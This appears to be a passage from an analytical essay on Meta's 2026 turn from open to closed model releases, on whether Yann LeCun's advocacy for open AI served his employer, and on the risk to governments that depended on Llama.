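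In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its expensive new Superintelligence Labs, as a closed product. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. Meta's shares rose 6%. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models. In August, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough for a laptop.

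Zuckerberg released a 6,500-word essay the same day, warning against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control advanced AI (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He also asked American officials to rethink their hostility to distillation and to remove hurdles for American open models, including in access to training data. These changes would help Meta, much as OpenAI's thresholds might have helped OpenAI. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important. But he said that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if those systems were fully open.

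Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, under a licence with "limited commercial terms". By then Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, referred to security and performance. Meta now seems to release good models but keep its best one to itself. It says it checked Muse Spark Open for severe risks against thresholds that a model must meet before release. The critics of 2023 had asked for something like this, and LeCun had never named such a threshold.

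Nolan suggests that Meta returned to openness partly to regain momentum after its models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. That fits the commercial explanation well, because a company that is behind gains attention and allies by giving its model away, and gives up fewer sales than a company with a leading model would.

### Whether LeCun spoke for his employer

Critics had reason to be suspicious of LeCun while he worked for Meta. Tegmark complained of "corporate lobbying" in 2023, and LeCun admitted to TIME that his job influenced his opinion to some extent. He agreed with Meta on open release, regulation of research and the motives of its competitors.

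His defenders reply that he held these views before Llama and has kept them since he left Meta. There is some support for the first claim. At VivaTech, LeCun said that Meta's leaders had debated every week whether to open Llama 2, and that he and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had argued vehemently for it. Zuckerberg finally agreed and asked them how to do it, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. If so, LeCun helped make Meta's policy before he defended it in public. But this is his own account, given three years later, and it shows only that he favoured openness before Llama 2 came out.

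The evidence from after LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 is stronger. He says that Zuckerberg had created a new group that pulled FAIR, the research lab LeCun had founded, into short-term work on language models, and that there was talk of restricting what its researchers could publish. He then founded AMI Labs, which builds what he calls world models, systems that predict the consequences of actions. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, a report from another conference that summer, Dina (2026) writes that LeCun thinks language models are a dead end.

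At the United Nations in June 2026, LeCun said his message was "very similar" to the one he had given the Security Council 18 months earlier. He said governments should embrace open platforms, and that limiting access to AI for security reasons was "akin to medieval obscurantism". Meta had by then closed its newest model, so he was defending a policy that his former employer had partly abandoned. When the journalist Steven Levy remarked at VivaTech that people no longer saw Meta as carrying the torch, LeCun answered gently, with a pun on PyTorch, Meta's free programming library. He says he remains on good terms with Zuckerberg.

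LeCun also has a new commercial interest in AMI Labs, which raised €1 billion in a single day in early 2026 and which TechCentral.ie describes as open source too. Rules on research and development would affect it directly. His claim that language models are neither very dangerous nor very smart will also appeal to investors in a rival technology. But AMI does not need governments to protect open language models, and LeCun could have dropped the subject when he left Meta without any obvious disadvantage. Instead, he kept campaigning and spent time on a joint model that Meta's leaders had declined to back.

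LeCun therefore very likely believes what he says. This doesn't make him right, and a sincere scientist can still be useful to a company. LeCun made the same point in 2023, when he told Hinton that he was inadvertently helping the lobbyists. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta had a Turing Award winner arguing before the Senate and the Security Council for a policy that suited its business.

### Governments that had relied on Llama

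A ministry that had downloaded Llama could keep using it after Meta's retreat. This is a real advantage over Fable's foreign customers, who lost their service overnight. But the ministry could no longer expect a better Llama. Mozilla found that the length of task the best closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model that isn't improved for a year falls behind in task length by a further factor of about 4.5 (2^(12 ÷ 5.5)).

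LeCun presented Llama to the Security Council as his main evidence that open models could serve the world, and 16 months later Meta released its newest model as a closed one. Governments that planned around one company's releases had relied on a business decision that nobody had promised to repeat. A government can protect itself fairly cheaply by keeping copies of models from several developers and building its services so that it can replace one model with another. In 2026 that would have meant including Chinese models, despite any political trouble that caused. Training its own model would give a government control of the next release, but LeCun says most countries cannot afford to do so.
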